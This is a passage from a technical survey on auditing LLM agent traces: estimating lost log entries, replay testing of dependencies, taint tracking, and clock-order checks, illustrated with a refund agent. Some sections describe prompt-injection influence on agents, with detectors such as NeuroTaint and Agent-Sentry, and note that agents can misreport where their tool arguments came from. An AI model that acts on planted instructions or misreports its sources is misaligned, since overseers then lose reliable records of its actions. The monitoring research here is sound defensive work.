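Theodoro's four earlier studies examined less orderly deployments. Live agents worked through queues of customer or infrastructure tickets while their actions were recorded in the harness's trace, a gateway's log and the end state. Theodoro then simulated losses by repeatedly deleting random entries from these complete records, and checked how often the interval contained the true count.

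| Fault | Hit rate with the fault | Hit rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records by content, customer tickets | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| Matching records by content, infrastructure tickets | 40.1% | 94.6% |
| A script tool whose individual actions no log lists | 75.9% | 94.6% |
| A log that loses all of a script's entries together | 46.9% | 95.2% |
| A fifth more loss among actions that the end state cannot show | 18.7% | 95.2% |
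| Loss in blocks of 12 consecutive actions | 55.9% | 95.2% |

**Inexact matching.** In the refund example, suppose the records share no identifier and the shop wrongly matches 3 of the 6 actions found only in the end state with similar entries in the telemetry. The counts become 63 actions in both records, 37 only in the telemetry and 3 only in the end state. The estimated total falls from 110 to about 105, which is below the 106 actions actually found. Identifiers help only if the entries that carry them are genuine. The hit rate fell to 9.4 percent when Theodoro duplicated a twentieth of the entries in all three logs, and to zero when a twentieth were forged.

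In the study with the script tool, the gateway's log and the trace each had one entry per script, so neither listed the individual actions inside it. Theodoro had predicted that scripts would account for 5 to 30 percent of actions, but they accounted for 85.6 percent. A second model used scripts for 97 percent of its actions, and its hit rate was only 20 percent. Giving each scripted action its own record restored the first model's hit rate to 94.9 percent. Extracting the individual actions from the script's text was not enough when a log could lose the whole script at once.

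**Loss that depends on the action** breaks the independence assumption. Raising the loss by a tenth among actions that can't be seen in the end state cut the hit rate to 64.7 percent, and raising it by a fifth cut the rate to 18.7 percent, while the intervals barely widened. The hit rate recovered to 90.7 percent when the loss was raised by four-fifths, but only because the average interval had grown from 39 actions to about 1,900, which is too wide to be useful to an auditor.

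When one outage loses 12 neighbouring records, the ordinary interval treats them as 12 separate losses and is too narrow. In a repeat of the test on customer tickets, widening the interval by φ raised the share of intervals containing the true count to 95.2 percent. But when a session's three logs were all more likely or all less likely to keep records, the wider interval contained the true count only 49.5 percent of the time for customer tickets and 17.4 percent for infrastructure tickets.

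Theodoro calls these failures silent because nothing in the output identifies them. This is slightly too strong for the script tool, where intervals averaged 334 actions wide, compared with 39 in sessions without the tool. An auditor might notice such a wide interval but would not know its cause. The tests of action-dependent loss and block loss were added later to the registered plans, so their exact rates deserve less weight than the fact that the method can fail in these ways.

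### When a counter is better

A much simpler way to detect missing records is to number them. *The Syslog Protocol* (Gerhards, 2009), a widely used logging standard, defines an optional number that starts at 1 and increases with every message. If a log contains messages 1, 2, 3 and 6, then messages 4 and 5 are missing. But if messages 7 and 8 were the last ones sent and are also lost, no later number reveals the gap. The count also returns to 1 whenever the logging program restarts.

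Theodoro compared capture-recapture with a counter at the gateway, using the recorded customer tickets and simulated loss of records. The counter method included an estimate of how many records were lost at the end. Some hit rates differ slightly from those in the previous table because different records were randomly deleted.

| Kind of loss | Capture-recapture | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Records lost one by one | 95.2% | 94.4% |
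| A fifth more loss among actions that the end state cannot show | 25.4% | 95.2% |
| Loss in blocks of 12 actions | 57.4% | 0% |
| One loss rate shared by all the logs of a session | 19.4% | 48.0% |
| One action in 20 bypasses the gateway | 92.6% | 0.2% |

The capture-recapture figures use the ordinary interval, so they understate how well the widened interval can perform when records are lost in blocks. When records disappeared one by one, the counter's interval was about a third narrower than the capture-recapture interval. A counter is therefore the better choice if it numbers every action and records are lost independently. It fails if an agent can bypass it. A counter on tool calls would also assign only one number to a refund script, however many payments the script made.

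If a payments database numbers every payment without gaps, the last number is the exact total, regardless of what the logs recorded. If the shop can read that number, it doesn't need to estimate. Estimation becomes useful when several programs act without shared numbering, or when the shop can't read the last number.

The live test was of this second kind, which partly explains why the counter did so badly. The test's two originators had no common counter, and the outages removed records in blocks. The counter also had no access to the end state, so the comparison reflects differences in both information and method.

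### Six conditions to check in advance

Theodoro uses the five studies to derive six conditions for relying on the estimate. An operator has to check them by examining the deployment, because the estimate does not show whether they hold.

1. **No counter of all the actions can be read.** The operator lists every program that can act and every system that receives actions, and asks whether any one of them numbers everything. If one does, its count makes the estimate unnecessary.
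2. **Records match exactly.** The harness or client library should attach an identifier that the model cannot alter. A test run with several identical refunds would show whether the logs keep them apart and whether any entries are duplicated.
3. **At least two logs itemise every channel, and neither loses a batch as a unit.** The operator can run a script with, say, 20 known actions and check for 20 entries in each log. Interrupting the logging during another script would show whether its entries disappear together.
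4. **One witness is of a different kind.** If two logs pass through the same relay or depend on the same server, the operator needs something else, such as the final state of the payments database.
5. **The different witness shows the actions that the logs lost together as readily as it shows the rest.** The operator can cause outages in a test system that keeps a full ledger, then compare the two shares.
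6. **The interval allows for loss in blocks.** The operator finds out whether the logging software sends records in batches or drops everything during an outage. If so, the interval has to take account of differences between sessions.

Theodoro provides a small program that checks some of this from a map of the deployment's logs, such as whether at least two witnesses cover each route and whether they all arrive through one pipeline. The program cannot check whether the map is correct or omits a route.

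The fifth condition is the hardest to establish. It held on average in the live test, since the end state showed 59.6 percent of the actions that both kinds of telemetry had lost and 60.4 percent of the others. But this depended on the sessions starting at different times, so that each outage hit some near the beginning and others near the end. The end state showed only 44 percent of actions from the first fifth of a session, because later work often overwrote them, and 81 percent of those from the last fifth.

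A shop whose agents all start work at 9:00 would not have this protection. If a relay failed at opening time, the lost actions would mostly be early ones, which are rarely visible in the end state. Theodoro calculates that an outage that removed exactly the first fifth of every session would make the estimate too low by about 32 actions for every 100 lost, while an outage in the last fifth would make it too high by about 44.

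An operator who doubts the independence assumption can state how badly it might fail. Theodoro measures this with an odds ratio, which here equals the true number of unseen actions divided by the estimated number. In the refund example, a ratio of 2 would mean 8 unseen actions instead of 4, for a total of 114. In half of the live runs where the ratio could be calculated, it lay between 0.83 and 1.29. Intervals that allowed for any ratio from 1 to 1.5 contained the true count in 271 of the 277 runs and were 40 actions wide on average. However, Theodoro chose that range of ratios after seeing the results.

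If an operator cannot justify any limit, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise against giving an estimate. The shop could still report that its agent took at least 106 actions, if it matched the records correctly.

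## Testing dependencies by replaying a run with one input changed

A trace that contains every action still does not show which inputs determined each one. A log can record that the memory item (2) was in the model's input when the model called the script (5), but not whether the agent would have paid another account if the item had been different.

Wang and colleagues use "depend-on" for what affected how a step went and "trigger" for what affected whether it happened at all. An input that only changed when the step happened did not trigger it. They write that a step may consume ten artifacts and depend on one. A step can also depend on another step, so even a complete copy of the model's input may not include everything the step could have depended on.

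Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to its history should back the claim with an executed test, or with an estimator that such tests have validated. The tester freezes a state partway through the run, changes only the history the agent sees, and lets the agent continue. They also want the tester to measure how closely the restored state matches the original. Several published methods already replay runs with a change, but none of those they name reports this measurement.

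### A worked test of one step

The test for a single step goes as follows:

1. List the candidate relations between this step and everything earlier.
2. Restore the state just before the step, and check that it matches the record.
3. Rerun the step several times with nothing changed, as a baseline.
4. Change one input and rerun the step the same number of times.
5. Compare the two sets of reruns. Different arguments indicate a "depend-on", and a missing step indicates a "trigger".
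6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for each candidate, then divide the number of real relations in the graph by the number of real relations found.

The table applies this to the script call (5), with invented counts and 20 reruns per row. The tester reads the call the model proposes but does not run the script.

| Change to the model's input | Reruns that called the script | Calls with a different amount or account | Relation to the script call |
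|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 19 | 0 | |
| Memory item (2) gives another account | 19 | 19 (account) | Depend-on |
| Lookup result (4) gives a price of $45 | 20 | 20 (amount) | Depend-on |
| Request (1) asks for half the money back | 18 | 18 (amount) | Depend-on |
| Lookup result (4) reports no such order | 0 | – | Trigger |
| Request (1) asks only when the kettle was delivered | 0 | – | Trigger |
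| Lookup result (4) names another courier | 19 | 0 | None |
| Lookup call (3) uses another search term, with the same result | 20 | 0 | None |

In one baseline rerun, the agent asked for a photograph of the kettle instead of paying, so one or two missing calls in another row are not evidence of a trigger.

The replays show five dependencies. Reading the run had suggested only four, because the request appeared to lead to the script call only through the order lookup. But when the lookup stays in the model's input and the request is changed to ask only for a delivery date, the customer gets no refund, so the request also triggers the call directly. Value matching found two of the five dependencies, which lowers its coverage from 0.5 to 0.4. The replays confirm both links, so its false-edge rate remains 0.

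This test finds only direct dependencies, because everything before the script call stays as recorded. To also capture the request's indirect influence, the tester would have to change the request at the start and rerun the whole task.

### When reruns differ by themselves

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two runs with the same input can differ. A tester who compared only one altered rerun with the original run could mistake this random variation for a dependency.

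*ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, uses a control it calls a paired placebo. It first re-executes every recorded action and checks that the environment's responses are byte-for-byte identical. It then replaces one action and lets the agent continue five times. For the placebo, it restores the original action and lets the agent continue from there another five times. The score is the difference between the two success rates, so a replacement doesn't look like a repair just because the run often succeeds on a second attempt.

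*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) also uses an unaltered rerun as its baseline, and reports the whole distribution of outcomes with confidence intervals. Its tests include artificial models whose causes are known in advance. Such tests are the only direct way to check whether a replay method identifies causes correctly.

Detecting a small effect takes many reruns. Suppose the customer's memory entry also included a note that the customer complains a lot, and the agent called the script in 19 of 20 reruns with the note and 15 of 20 without it. If the note had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 18 percent of the time. With 100 reruns per condition and the same proportions (95 and 75), that figure would be less than 0.1 percent.

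A tester can also reduce the randomness itself. *TRACER* (2026), which studies how much of each tool's output an agent should keep in its context, uses the same three random seeds for the altered and unaltered replays. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), the model picks each word by adding a random number to every candidate's score and choosing the highest total. The system stores those random numbers and reuses them after somebody edits the prompt, so any difference in the output comes from the edit. Both techniques require control over the model's sampling, which a tester using a provider's model may not have.

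It also helps to stop the replay soon after the change. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action that a web agent had chosen at its first step, then compared the altered runs with the originals. One step later, the agent chose the same action in only 28 percent of pairs, and the two runs were often on quite different pages. A difference five steps after a change could therefore come from any of the steps in between. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping everything before one decision fixed, editing only the model's input at that decision, and comparing several samples of the next action. The refund table uses the same design.

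Restoring a run's state can be difficult. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines how randomness and hidden state affect which reconstructed runs are fit for later analysis. In one of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's tests, all 24 replays agreed with the live run once the researchers restored the position of a random number stream. For a single model call, the state is mostly the model's full input. OpenTelemetry traces omit it by default, so a developer who hasn't turned on content recording would have no input to replay.

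### Effects that nobody can repeat

If the reruns in the table had executed their calls, the shop would have paid 115 refunds. Stopping each rerun at the proposed call prevents these payments and is enough to test what the call depended on.

The tester can supply the tool response that later steps need. *AgentCheck* (2026) places a program between the agent and its tools that can change a tool's response before the agent sees it. To test whether the reply (10) depended on the script's "OK" (8), a tester could replace "OK" with an error message and see whether the agent still tells the customer that the refund went through. Testing what happens inside the script requires running it on a copy of the payments database.

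Some systems, such as another company's bank, have no copy to replay against. *CausalFlow* (2026) re-executes steps where it can, for example in a Python interpreter, and otherwise predicts what would have happened, which is much weaker evidence. *TRACER* trained a model to predict how keeping all of a tool's output would change the later cost of a run, then checked the predictions by replaying the agent with and without the full output. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.66, and 84 percent of predictions had the right direction. A graph should therefore label relations based on predicted outcomes separately from those based on executed ones.

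### The number of reruns

Testing one step for the refund table took 160 model calls. A 100-step run has 4,950 pairs of an earlier and a later step, so 20 reruns per pair would total 99,000, not counting baselines or second alterations.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) shows how many replays an exhaustive test can require, even for one kind of input. The study deleted each document a search agent received, one at a time, keeping the earlier part of the run as logged and replaying the rest. Each search returned ten documents, so a run with five searches needed 50 replays.

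A tester could reduce the work by removing several unlikely inputs together and testing them individually only if the step changed, or by testing a random sample of candidates. Suppose a tester samples 200 of the 4,950 pairs and finds 20 real dependencies, 12 of which are in the graph. The estimated coverage is 12/20, or 0.6, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.78. This interval is wide, but it would be enough to reject a claim that the graph was nearly complete, and it requires about 4,000 altered reruns instead of 99,000. The sample has to be random because sampling only pairs suggested by value matching would leave the dependencies that value matching missed out of the estimate.

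### Edits that create unnatural inputs

An agent may react to the edit itself. In the web agent study, removing the chosen action led to a hallucinated output 38 percent of the time. A hallucinated output shows that the removal affected the agent, but not what the agent would have done on a page that never offered that action.

For the refund agent, deleting the memory item could make the agent ask the customer for an account number. The script call would then disappear, so the memory item would be a trigger under a literal reading of the definition. Replacing the number with another valid one gives a "depend-on" instead. Both results are correct because each edit tests something different, but a tester who used both edits would count six dependencies instead of five. As with completeness, the denominator depends on a choice, in this case which edits to use, so a coverage score should come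 with a list of the edits.

An edit can also contradict the rest of the input. If the customer had said the kettle cost $40, changing the price in the lookup result to $45 would create a conflict, and the agent might stop to ask about it. The safest edit is usually a plausible alternative that fits everything else the model sees. If several such edits have the same effect, the input is a more likely cause than an oddity in one edit. The irrelevant edit in the table, which changes only the courier, is a further check. If it had altered the call, the agent might have been reacting to any edit at all.

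### When either of two sources is enough

Suppose the order record had also listed the customer's account number. Deleting the memory item alone or the number in the order record alone would change nothing, because the model could take the number from the other source. A tester who removed one source at a time would wrongly conclude that the call depended on neither.

Replacing the number in one source gives more information. If the agent uses the new number from memory in 12 of 20 reruns, the memory item clearly has some influence. But the reruns show which source the agent follows when the two conflict, which is not necessarily the one it used in the original run, where they agreed.

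Removing both is a more reliable test. If the agent then stops naming the account, the call depended on the pair. Each relation in Wang and colleagues' scheme connects a step to one earlier item, so the graph would need extra notation to show that a step depended on either of two items.

*Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values to detect such cases, according to the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026). A source's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the sources could be added. The table compares two situations, where 1 means the agent can make the correct call and 0 means it cannot.

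| Sources in the model's input | Either source is enough | Both sources are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Memory item only | 1 | 0 |
| Order record only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When either source is enough, whichever comes first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. When both are needed, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each again has a value of 0.5. The values reveal that both sources matter, which single removals did not, but they do not distinguish the two situations. For that, the tester can calculate an interaction term:

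interaction = both − memory only − order only + neither

To measure how two sources interact, score each run 1 if it reproduces the original output and 0 if it doesn't, then take the score with both sources, subtract the score with each one alone, and add the score with neither. The result is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either source is enough, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when both are needed. The number of input combinations doubles with each added input, reaching 1,024 for ten inputs.

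The distinction matters if the account turns out to be outdated. If either source is enough, a shop that deletes the number only from the agent's memory may keep paying the old account, because the agent can still read the number in the order record.

### Replays that look for the decisive error

Most published replay studies have been used to find which step made a run fail, not what each step depended on. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used replay to label more than 2,000 runs from six multi-agent systems on six datasets of coding, mathematics and general tasks.

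For a failed run, they had a language model read the whole record and the correct solution, then propose a small correction to the first step. They reran everything after that step. If the run still failed, the model proposed a correction to the second step, and so on until a correction led to success. They labeled the first step whose correction worked as the decisive error. For a successful run, they corrupted a randomly chosen step and reran the rest. If the run then failed, they labeled the corrupted step as the decisive error.

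In the second method, the cause is known because Zhang and colleagues introduced the fault themselves. The first method is more vulnerable to chance because, as they describe it, it has no unaltered reruns for comparison. Suppose the real error is at step 11 and one rerun in ten would succeed without any correction. The chance that at least one of the first ten tests succeeds by luck, and gives the wrong label, is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. *ReplayRCA*'s placebo would correct for this.

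Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on these labels to find the decisive error by reading a trace instead of replaying the run. On a separate benchmark, Who&When, the model could also see the correct answer, and it found the exact step in 20.68 percent of failures from a hand-built agent system and 42.86 percent of failures from automatically built ones. Without the answer, its accuracy on the automatically built systems fell to 37.30 percent, slightly below the 38.83 percent of Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. Reading a trace was therefore a poor substitute for replaying it, at least with the models of that time.

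The labels behind these figures identify one step per run by its effect on the final result, so none of the figures measures dependency coverage. A run can contain dozens of real dependencies that don't affect whether it succeeds, and a successful refund run has no decisive error.

### Influence that survives paraphrase and memory

Information-flow tracking instead marks data from certain sources and follows the marks through the run to see whether they reach a sensitive action. In ordinary software, a tracker can follow a value through memory, but a language model may summarise or translate the text, or make a decision influenced by it without repeating any of it.

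*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a tracker that checks whether text from an untrusted source influenced an agent's later action. It adds a unique code to the text and checks whether the code appears in the action. It then looks for shared strings and similar meaning, both in the whole source and in parts of it. If it finds neither, it describes two situations to a language model, one with the original source and one with a neutral placeholder, and asks whether the agent would still have taken the action with the placeholder. NeuroTaint also stores its marks alongside the agent's memory, so it can connect a document from one session to an email in another.

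The method was tested on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, an untrusted source is meant to influence a sensitive action. The comparison system, FIDES, relies mainly on whether a path exists from a source to an action.

| Scenarios | Number | NeuroTaint reported influence | FIDES reported influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on which action the agent takes | 40 | 37 | 17 |
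| Influence across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Influence through several paraphrases | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| All scenarios with influence | 200 | 187 | 108 |
| Same topic, but no influence | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| All scenarios without influence | 200 | 16 | 106 |

NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935. It reported influence in all 14 scenarios where the source and the action only shared a topic, which is its main weakness. Refund runs would contain many such pairs, since the request, the order and the shop's policy all concern the same purchase.

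The recall of 0.935 is closer to dependency coverage than anything in *AgenTracer*, but it covers only links from untrusted sources to sensitive actions, so it would leave out the link between the order lookup and the agent's reply. The labels also come from how each scenario was designed, not from replaying what the agent did, which matters when an agent ignores a planted instruction. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547, partly because some attacks stopped before reaching the action, as Cai and colleagues note. Those runs had no influence to find, but their scenarios still counted as ones where the tracker should have found it.

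NeuroTaint's causal check also predicts the effect of removing a source without rerunning the agent. It removes one source at a time, so it too misses the dependency when either of two sources would be enough to cause the action. Cai and colleagues report both sources when they jointly cause an action, but this covers only the case where both are needed.

### Declared and reconstructed links

Replay and tracking are ways to try to discover dependencies, but having the agent declare them takes less work. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) adds instructions to the agent's prompt and extra fields to its tool calls, so that the agent reports where each argument came from and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The system removes the extra fields before the tool runs.

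Recording sources for each argument is more useful than recording them for the whole call. In the refund run, it would separate the source of the amount from the source of the account. Because agents can misreport their sources, Agent-Sentry also searches untrusted text for each value. This search would catch an agent that attributes an account number to the user when the number appears in an untrusted email. If the user's message and the email both contained the number, the search would not show which one the agent used. It could also miss a derived value, which may not appear in any source.

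Sequeira and colleagues evaluated the system as a defence, on 5,380 runs of seven agents. Its best version allowed 96.4 percent of harmless runs and blocked 96.8 percent of attacks. They do not report how many of the argument links were correct. The defence could work well even if many links were wrong, as long as attacks produced different patterns from normal use. Similarly, Zhao's counterfeit graphs predicted failure about as well as the recovered ones.

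AgentTrails needs no cooperation from the agent. After matching identifiers exactly, it gives a language model the draft graph and a list of looser matches, and the model proposes changes. Wu and colleagues accept a change only if it refers to existing nodes, respects the order of events and fits the graph's format. These rules prevent impossible links but not false ones, because a link to an unrelated earlier result can also satisfy them. Exact, possible and model-proposed links remain distinguishable, so somebody could score each kind separately.

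The 234 hand-annotated dependencies could eventually give a coverage score, but the score would measure agreement with people who read the traces. Testing each dependency with 20 altered reruns would take 4,680 model calls plus baselines, which is affordable. These tests would show how many of the annotated dependencies are real, but not how many real ones the annotators missed.

A developer can also restrict what a step can read. In *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, Rosen and Rosen (2026), of the company ThruWire, divide a task into nodes that may use only the inputs they declare. The system computes a fingerprint for each node from its specification, its inputs and the fingerprints of the nodes it depends on. If the fingerprint hasn't changed, the system reuses the stored result, which Rosen and Rosen call replay. Otherwise, it reruns that node and everything downstream.

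They compared this with two ordinary agents that updated a policy memo about telehealth. One also received a description of what had changed. Each system did each task three times with GPT-5.2.

| | Ordinary agent | Agent told of the change | Declared graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated edit: memo left unchanged | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unrelated edit: irrelevant material entered the memo | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
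| Relevant edit: new constraint appeared in the memo | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Relevant edit: consistency between the memo and intermediate documents | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The result for the unrelated edit follows almost directly from the design, since the system used the declared graph to determine that it should not rewrite the memo. The consistency score is more informative, but it comes from only three runs of one task. The graph-based system was not always faster. It took 73.6 seconds for the relevant edit, compared with 38.7 and 31.1 for the agents.

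This experiment measures the benefit of declaring dependencies, not their coverage. If the system blocks undeclared inputs, no dependency on an artifact can be missing from the graph. But a node may declare five inputs and be affected by only one, so the false-edge rate could be high. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), a paper on repairing an agent's work after a faulty memory, describes how missing links leave contaminated results in place and false links cause the system to discard good ones.

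### What each method misses and adds

The methods fail in different places, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than a high score from any one.

| Method | Dependencies it misses | Links it adds falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Value matching | Transformed values, and influence on whether a step happens | Coincidental matches, and the wrong one of two sources with the same value |
| Tracking by path | Sources nobody marked, and memory from earlier sessions if the marks are not stored with it | Sources that were present but had no effect |
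| Tracking by meaning, with a model as judge | Influence that fades over several paraphrases | Sources on the same topic as the action |
| Replay with one input changed | Sources that are each sufficient, effects too small for the number of reruns, and inputs nobody changed | Reactions to an unnatural edit, and random variation if there is no baseline |

Replay is the only one of the four methods that tests the definition of dependence directly, but it is too slow to run on every refund. A shop could run value matching on all its traces and replay a random sample of steps to measure how many dependencies the matching misses. Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept validated estimators of this kind. *Bridge Evidence* comes closest to producing the necessary ground truth, because it tests every document an agent saw. However, it uses the results to measure how useful each document was and does not score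 a provenance graph against them.

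## Checking a trace for contradictions in order and validity

A program can check a trace for contradictions using only the trace, by comparing its entries with each other. If a trace dates a lookup's result before the lookup, at least one of the two times is wrong. The program cannot determine which, so it can count contradictions but cannot calculate the trace's accuracy.

### An ordering rule for each relation

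Wang and colleagues set a time rule for seven of their nine relations. They date a step by its start and an artifact by the end of the step that produced it. Most of the rules closely resemble W3C's constraints for valid PROV records.

| Relation | Wang and colleagues' rule | Closest W3C constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A step starts no earlier than the artifact it uses exists | An entity's generation precedes its use |
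| Generate | An artifact is no earlier than the start of the step that produced it | An activity's start precedes whatever it generates |
| Derive | The derived content is later than its source | The source's generation strictly precedes that of the derived entity |
| Depend-on | The dependent step is later than what it depended on | None for dependence as such, only the rule for use |
| Trigger | The cause is earlier than the step | An entity that triggers an activity exists before the activity starts |
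| Update | The new version is later than the old one | The rule for derivation |
| Invalidate | The invalidating information is later than the item's creation | An entity's generation and all its uses precede its invalidation |

"Support" and "contradict" have no time rule because they compare contents. The database entry (6) would support the reply (10) whichever came first.

The two schemes differ most on invalidation. In PROV, invalidation ends an entity's existence, so a record of a later use is not credible. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, an invalid memory item stays in the store, where an agent can still read it. They give such a read as an example of a temporal inconsistency, but their rule for "invalidate" does not forbid it, so a checker needs a separate test of validity.

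W3C's constraints also ignore recorded times, because times from different sources may follow different timelines. A program checks the constraints by drawing an arrow for every "precedes" and looking for a loop with at least one arrow that means "strictly before". Suppose a graph of the refund run showed that the new memory entry (9) derived from the reply (10) and that the reply derived from the entry. Each would have to be older than the other, which is impossible whatever the recorded times. A lookup result with an early timestamp would pass, because it forms no such loop. W3C does let an application flag suspicious times separately.

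### Running the check on the refund trace

A simple checker can combine these tests:

1. For each relation with a time rule, find the times of both ends. If one is missing, add 1 to the relations that could not be checked.
2. Otherwise, add 1 to the checks, and add 1 to the violations if the times break the rule.
3. For each read of an item with a validity period, add 1 to the checks, and add 1 to the violations if the read falls outside the period.
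4. Search the relations for impossible loops and report them separately.

The table applies this to the refund run, with invented times. The memory item was valid until 10:00:00, when the bank's notice arrived.

| What the trace or graph contains | Recorded times | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup (3) generated its result (4) | Start 10:05:20, result 10:05:18 | Violation |
| The script call (5) generated "OK" (8) | Start 10:06:00, "OK" 10:06:02 | Pass |
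| The step that called the script (5) used the lookup result (4) | Result 10:05:18, step 10:06:00 | Pass |
| The script call (5) depended on the lookup result (4) | Result 10:05:18, call 10:06:00 | Pass |
| The script call (5) depended on the memory item (2) | Item weeks old, call 10:06:00 | Pass |
| The account number derived from the order record (4) | Record 10:05:18, number 10:06:00 | Pass |
| The agent read the memory item (2) | Valid until 10:00:00, read 10:05:00 | Violation |

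The trace has two violations in seven checks and no loops. The account number came from memory, but the agent wrongly declared that it was derived from the order record, and that declared derivation passes.

The number of violations also depends on what the checker treats as a use. The harness resends the conversation, so the outdated item stays in the input of the four model calls after the read. If the checker tested those calls too, it would report five violations instead of one for the same outdated item.

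### Clocks on different machines

In the refund trace, the harness dated the lookup call, and the order server, whose clock was three seconds slow, dated the result.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), which proposes an architecture for systems of many agents, allows for such errors by representing each timestamp as a range. If the clocks may be wrong by up to 1.5 seconds, the call happened between 10:05:18.5 and 10:05:21.5, and the result between 10:05:16.5 and 10:05:19.5. These ranges overlap, so the timestamps don't show which came first, and the check should count as unresolved. If the error were at most half a second, the ranges would not overlap and the check would still show a violation. A violation count therefore needs a stated allowance for clock error. A larger allowance removes false alarms but can also hide real faults.

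Delayed export has a similar effect. If a log server dates each record when it arrives, a payment record delayed by a five-minute outage will appear to come after the message that confirmed the payment. Keeping the original event time avoids this.

Traces of parallel agents are harder to check because even small clock errors matter when events are close together. If one agent updates a customer's entry while another reads it, their timestamps may not show which version the second agent received. A version number in the record of the read would identify it without relying on clocks.

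### Order without clocks

In 1978, Leslie Lamport defined a relation called happened-before, which orders events by how information could have travelled. One event happened before another if it came earlier in the same program, if it was the sending of a message and the other was its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from it to the other. As *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part V* (2026) notes, exactly one of three things is true of any two events A and B: A happened before B, B happened before A, or the two are concurrent, with no causal connection.

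The example below has three machines: the harness, the order server and a computer running a second agent.

| Event | Time on the machine's own clock | Lamport clock | Vector clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness sends the lookup (3) | 10:05:20 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| The order server receives it | 10:05:17 | 2 | (1, 1, 0) |
| The order server sends the result (4) | 10:05:18 | 3 | (1, 2, 0) |
| The harness receives the result | 10:05:21 | 4 | (2, 2, 0) |
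| The second agent answers another customer | 10:05:19 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |

According to the wall clocks, the order server responded two seconds before the harness sent its request. The happened-before relation gives the right order, because the server could not have received the request before the harness sent it.

A Lamport clock is a counter that each machine raises by 1 at every event and attaches to its messages. A machine that receives a higher number continues counting from that number. The counter never contradicts the causal order, but *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) points out that a single number cannot show that two events are concurrent. Here, the second agent's answer has a lower number than the lookup result, although neither affected the other.

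A vector clock keeps one counter per machine. In *The Computer System Trail* (2026), a machine raises its own counter at each event. When it receives a message, it compares its counters for the other machines with those in the message and keeps the higher value for each. One event came before another if none of its counters is higher and at least one is lower. The vectors (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1) each have a counter higher than the other's, so the events are concurrent.

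Some tracing systems, including Rhodes and Kang's event stream, already record part of this order. OpenTelemetry's nested spans put an outer operation before an inner one, but they order two operations under the same parent only by time. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) attaches vector clocks to all messages between agents, so a monitor can tell which earlier events an agent could have learned about.

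Vector clocks can also expose false dependencies. If a graph recorded the refund as depending on the second agent's answer, the clocks would show that no recorded message could have carried the answer's influence to the refund. This works only if every channel carries the clocks, because two agents that share a memory store without them can influence each other while appearing concurrent.

### The history of a memory item

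An agent's memory lasts beyond a single run, so one trace rarely contains the whole history of an item in memory. Wang and colleagues recommend storing that history with the item, including its source, author, supporting evidence and earlier versions. They also recommend logging the query for each retrieval, the items returned, their validity and the later steps they affected. For the account number, these records might look like this:

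| Part of the history | Example |
|---|---|
| Origin | The customer's message of 3 March |
| Write time and author | 3 March at 14:10, the refund agent |
| Version | 2, replacing an earlier account |
| Period for which it holds | From 3 March until the bank's notice on 12 May |
| Invalidated by | The bank's notice |
| Later uses | Refunds on 9 April and 12 May |

From the list of later uses, the shop can find refunds that may have gone to the wrong account, so it doesn't have to review every run. It can then use replay to test whether each refund actually depended on the item.

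When an agent rewrites its own memory, it can copy an outdated fact into a new version. When the refund agent adds the kettle refund to the customer's entry (9), the new version still contains the old account number. If the store invalidated only the previous version, the next run would read the old number from a version with a recent date, and the checker would find no violation. Storing each fact separately, or invalidating every copy of a fact when one copy is invalidated, would prevent this.

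*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that stores each fact separately and applies fixed rules to changes. In its example, a user states on day 1 that a service runs on PostgreSQL 14, a database program. On day 3, a document gives version 12, which the memory stores as disputed because it ranks users above documents as sources. On day 9, a migration log shows version 16, so the memory ends the validity of the version 14 entry and adds an entry for version 16. On day 10, the memory returns 16 when asked for the current version and 14 when asked about day 6.

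Overwriting the old entry would have lost that second answer. In tests on simulated coding sessions, Mem0, a memory system that overwrites items, correctly answered 27 of 93 questions about earlier dates, compared with 69 for LEDGER. However, the two systems differ in other ways, and Islam and colleagues wrote both LEDGER and the test, and both use the same ranking of sources. Giving the model the entire history produced 74 correct answers but used far more text.

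Deletion limits what anyone can reconstruct later. If the user asks LEDGER on day 12 to forget the database, it erases both entries and keeps only a marker that something was there. This protects the user, but an auditor can no longer learn from the memory which version an earlier run relied on.

### When a fact was true and when the store learned it

A memory item needs two kinds of dates. Islam and colleagues call them valid time, the period in which a fact was true, and recording time, when the fact was added to memory. A database that keeps both is bitemporal.

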